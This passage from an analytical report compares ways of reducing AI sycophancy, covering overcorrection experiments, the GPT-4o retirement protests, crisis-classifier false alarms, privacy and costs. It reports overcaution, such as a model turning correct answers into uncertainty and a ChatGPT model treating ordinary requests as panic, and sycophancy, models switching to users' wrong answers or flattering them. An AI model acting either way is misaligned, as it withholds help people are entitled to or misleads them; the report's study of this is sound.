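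Simpler methods have similar side effects. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, altered a small Llama model's internal activity to make it disagree more. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had been clearly sycophantic, for example by agreeing both with users who preferred cats and with users who preferred dogs. But the model also became 20% less likely to agree with established facts, such as that the Earth is round.

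*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested the cheapest method, a written instruction not to be sycophantic. The instruction reduced switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 points. However, when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without reasoning first, about 21% of their correct answers turned into expressions of uncertainty. A user who asks whether a medicine is safe and gets "I'm not sure" still lacks the answer, even if the model has not misled them.

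Better reasoning seems to make models less likely to reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which users tentatively suggested the right answer after a model got a question wrong. Models trained on ordinary examples of resisting users accepted 27 to 47% of these corrections. Models rewarded for useful steps of reasoning accepted 65 to 80%, and were also about twice as likely to answer correctly when a user suggested something false. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes depends on how much a model can write before it answers. Leading assistants may therefore reject fewer valid corrections than the small models used in most of these experiments, but a company would have to check this.

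### Removing a bias or adding disagreement

Rose was somewhat willing to presume that removing an abnormal exposure is safe, but wanted evidence for the safety of anything added. OpenAI removed such an exposure when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update it had released a few days earlier. Dropping a reward for users' thumbs-up clicks and leaving out warmth training are similar steps. There is some evidence that leaving out warmth training is safe, because the original models in the warmth experiment, which had not received it, made fewer errors than the warmth-trained versions.

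Training a model to hold its ground, altering its internal activity and instructing it to resist users are all additions, and the experiments on overcorrection show why Rose's demand for evidence makes sense for them. A company would need to report how often its new model rejects correct objections and how often it accepts false ones. It would also need to test the model with people in despair, whom routine disagreement could harm.

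A company can't avoid this burden just by removing a bad reward, because most of the sycophancy may remain.

GPT-5.2 Instant, for a time ChatGPT's most used model, shows how an addition can irritate people who don't need it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports that the earlier model could be preachy and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions, with phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." According to Entrepreneur, users complained that it "infantilized" them by treating requests for information as panic, and some cancelled their subscriptions. This tone may have come from safety training rather than from an attempt to reduce flattery. Either way, the model treated contented users as distressed, so a population-wide measure can cause false alarms too.

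The correction may also have gone too far. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model first tells the user they're not broken. The new model leaves that out but later says that finding love there is "harder for high-quality people", which is flattery. One example doesn't show how the new model usually behaves, but a company that responds to complaints about preachiness can easily bring back some of the sycophancy it had removed.

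### People who value affirmation

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used word lists to estimate that 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. About 8% concerned custom instructions for reducing it. These estimates are rough because word lists can easily misclassify comments, and people who post on such a forum are not typical users.

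Users who valued affirmation included people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or manage a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. Other users thought that isolated people and those with mental health problems were the most likely to become dependent on affirmation. The people a less sycophantic model is most meant to protect may therefore also lose the most from the change.

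However, affirmation can be accurate, and a less sycophantic model should still tell someone who was hit that they did not deserve it. Users would lose the comfort that goes beyond the facts. It is hard to know how much good that comfort does, because people may be grateful for it even when it has misled them.

Noshin and colleagues propose adjusting the amount of affirmation to the context instead of removing sycophancy entirely. A company would then have to recognise who needs comfort and who is in danger from it, and these may be the same people. The proposal therefore has the same detection problem as a high-risk strategy, with the added risk that a mistake would give more flattery to someone who is becoming delusional.

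### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought GPT-4o back as an option within days after users protested. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. The protests are the best evidence of what a company risks by withdrawing a model that many people found sycophantic, although users lost much more than the model's flattery.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o during the first protest. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Some people said that GPT-5 was less creative, while others objected mainly to losing a choice they had paid for. Lai found that this loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts,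 all using a protest hashtag, so they can't show how most users felt.

The movement lasted well beyond the first protest. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* and found that people also questioned whether the newer models were adequate replacements. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that some paying subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and needed more time to move their work to another model. It said their feedback had shaped the personality of later models.

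By the second retirement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, but for a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Over 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, according to Small (2026), but OpenAI retired it anyway. This time it gave about two weeks' notice and offered users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Those steps may have made the change easier for users, but many of the people who cared most may already have left.

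Letting users adjust an assistant's warmth could also undo part of the benefit. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warmer, accuracy fell less consistently than when they trained models to be warmer. But with users who held false beliefs, it fell by up to 12 points in one open model and 14 in another. If people who want validation are the most likely to choose a warmer setting, their exposure to sycophancy could stay high even as the average user's falls.

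Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that some users made their own substitutes for GPT-4o. Anyone who does this may lose the company's crisis banners and other safeguards along with the old model, so the change could increase their risk.

### Commercial incentives

Sycophancy can be profitable for companies, since participants in the *Science* experiments said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic assistant. Jiang and colleagues argue that sycophantic replies keep users engaged, so companies have little incentive to remove them completely. They conclude that sycophancy is unlikely to be eliminated at its source and recommend detecting it instead.

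Their own results suggest that the incentive is less one-sided. Among 12 models, those that scored higher on LMArena, a ranking based largely on users' votes, were less likely to reverse their opinion to please a user. People may have voted for these models because they were more capable, but they did not penalise them for being less sycophantic. Some of the Reddit users had switched to another assistant because ChatGPT flattered them too much. Keeping a sycophantic model can also be expensive. Small notes that several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI specifically mention GPT-4o.

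Still, a company hears much more about the drawbacks of reducing sycophancy than about the benefits. A subscriber who misses GPT-4o can cancel or start a petition, but someone who would have become delusional without the change has no reason to contact the company. This is Rose's prevention paradox, and it gives a company a commercial reason to stop reducing sycophancy too early.

### False alarms

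A high-risk strategy can leave most people's assistant unchanged, but it affects many people by mistake. The language model that audits the mental health chatbot Ash wrongly flagged 5 (0.84%) of 594 conversations without suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If a system wrongly flagged the same share of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would affect about 10 million people a week. Because the rate is based on five errors, the number could plausibly be from 3 million to 23 million. The number might be lower on a general assistant, where most conversations have less to do with suicide, or higher if the system checked several conversations per user.

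How much these mistakes matter depends on how the system treats the people it misclassifies. People can quickly ignore a needless crisis banner. An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly puts in its teenage version loses access to some material unless they prove their age to an outside company, Persona. According to TechRadar, OpenAI says that Persona tells it only whether the person is an adult, and that the data is deleted after the check. If 1.1 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users are adults, misclassifying 1% of them would leave about 11 million people to choose between proving their age and losing access.

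Mistaking an adult for a minor is more serious on Claude.ai, which does not allow users under 18. If someone says in a conversation that they are a minor, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables it if the review confirms their age. An adult wrongly judged to be a minor in that review would lose their account.

Switching users to a model they don't want takes away a choice, even though it requires no effort from them. Wu describes how ChatGPT's switching of models in emotional conversations became part of the dispute over GPT-4o. People who had fought to keep GPT-4o could find another model answering when they most wanted the old one. If a user is in danger, that may be exactly what the safeguard is for, but someone grieving normally would experience it as an intrusion.

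A well-trained model can sometimes avoid such mistakes without a separate system. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of artificial, harmless requests related to suicide, such as questions about prevention research. A refusal is not the same as a false flag, but the result shows that a model can respond carefully to real danger without turning away many people who are safe.

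### Privacy, stigma and silence

Under a high-risk strategy, everyone the company might need to protect loses some privacy, because it has to scan all their conversations to find the few people in danger. Nearly all of them get no direct benefit. The loss is greater if staff read flagged conversations, or if the system keeps notes about a person's mental health or contacts a friend or parent. Changing the model also uses private data, since companies study large samples of conversations to train and test it, but this does not require judging each user's mental health.

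A flag can also carry a stigma. Someone who gets a different assistant because a classifier flagged them as unstable may feel ashamed, whether or not the classifier is right. An alert to a parent or friend can change how that person sees the user long after the crisis has passed. Making the model less sycophantic for everyone avoids this because it does not single anyone out. It is unclear how common this harm is, but a company could find out by asking people it had flagged.

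The most serious drawback may be that some people learn to hide their distress because they fear an alert or a switch of model. In the earlier break-even example, a company detected 70% of high-risk cases in time. If two in seven of the people it would have detected hide their distress, detection falls to 50%, and the high-risk strategy prevents no more harm than the population measure, even if every case arises in the high-risk group. These people also lose some of the benefit of a better model, because it cannot respond to what they don't tell it.

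A company could discourage fewer users from speaking openly by making the response to a flag less threatening. People have less reason to avoid a banner than a message to their parents. But the mildest responses may also protect people the least, so a company may have to accept that a stronger safeguard will leave some users silent.

### How the costs grow

| Cost | Who bears it | How it grows with the number of users |
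|---|---|---|
| Training and testing a less sycophantic model | The company | Hardly at all, but it returns with each new model |
| Less warmth, and disputes about true statements | All users | In proportion |
| Lost subscriptions | The company | In proportion to the users who prefer flattery |
| Building and updating classifiers | The company | Hardly at all, but it returns as models and users change |
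| Scanning conversations | The company in computing, all users in privacy | In proportion to the number of messages |
| False alarms | People flagged by mistake | In proportion |
| Human review | The company, and the people whose chats staff read | In proportion to the number of flags |

The main expense of a population strategy is training a less sycophantic model. This costs about the same whether a million people use the model or a billion, so the cost per person falls as the service grows. The new model need not cost more to run than the current one, unless it avoids sycophancy by reasoning for longer before each reply.

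Much of the expense of a high-risk strategy grows with use. If a detection system for ChatGPT had the Ash model's error rate and also caught the 1.8 million users a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, it would flag about 12 million people a week. Reviewing each case for five minutes would take a million hours a week, the work of more than 28,000 full-time staff. A company could send only the most serious cases to staff, but it would then rely on software to pick them out. It would also have to keep the software up to date. The detectors of sycophantic replies that Jiang and colleagues tested did worse on models they had not been trained on, so each new model release could make an old detector less reliable.

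Published accounts give little idea of how much money each strategy costs. Anthropic describes its classifier, crisis banner and reviews of suspected minors without giving their costs. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, it didn't estimate how many subscribers it would lose. Comparing the strategies in money would require both kinds of figure, along with the cost of training each model and running the classifiers.

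The balance may be different for a small company. Suppose a mental health app has 100,000 conversations a week, one per user, and 1% involve suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With the same error rate, the system would flag about 1,800 conversations a week, which four or five people could review. The company may be unable to retrain the model it rents from a larger developer, but it can change the model's instructions cheaply. It would need to check that the new instructions don't make correct answers sound uncertain. The larger developer can spread the cost of better training across every product that uses its model.
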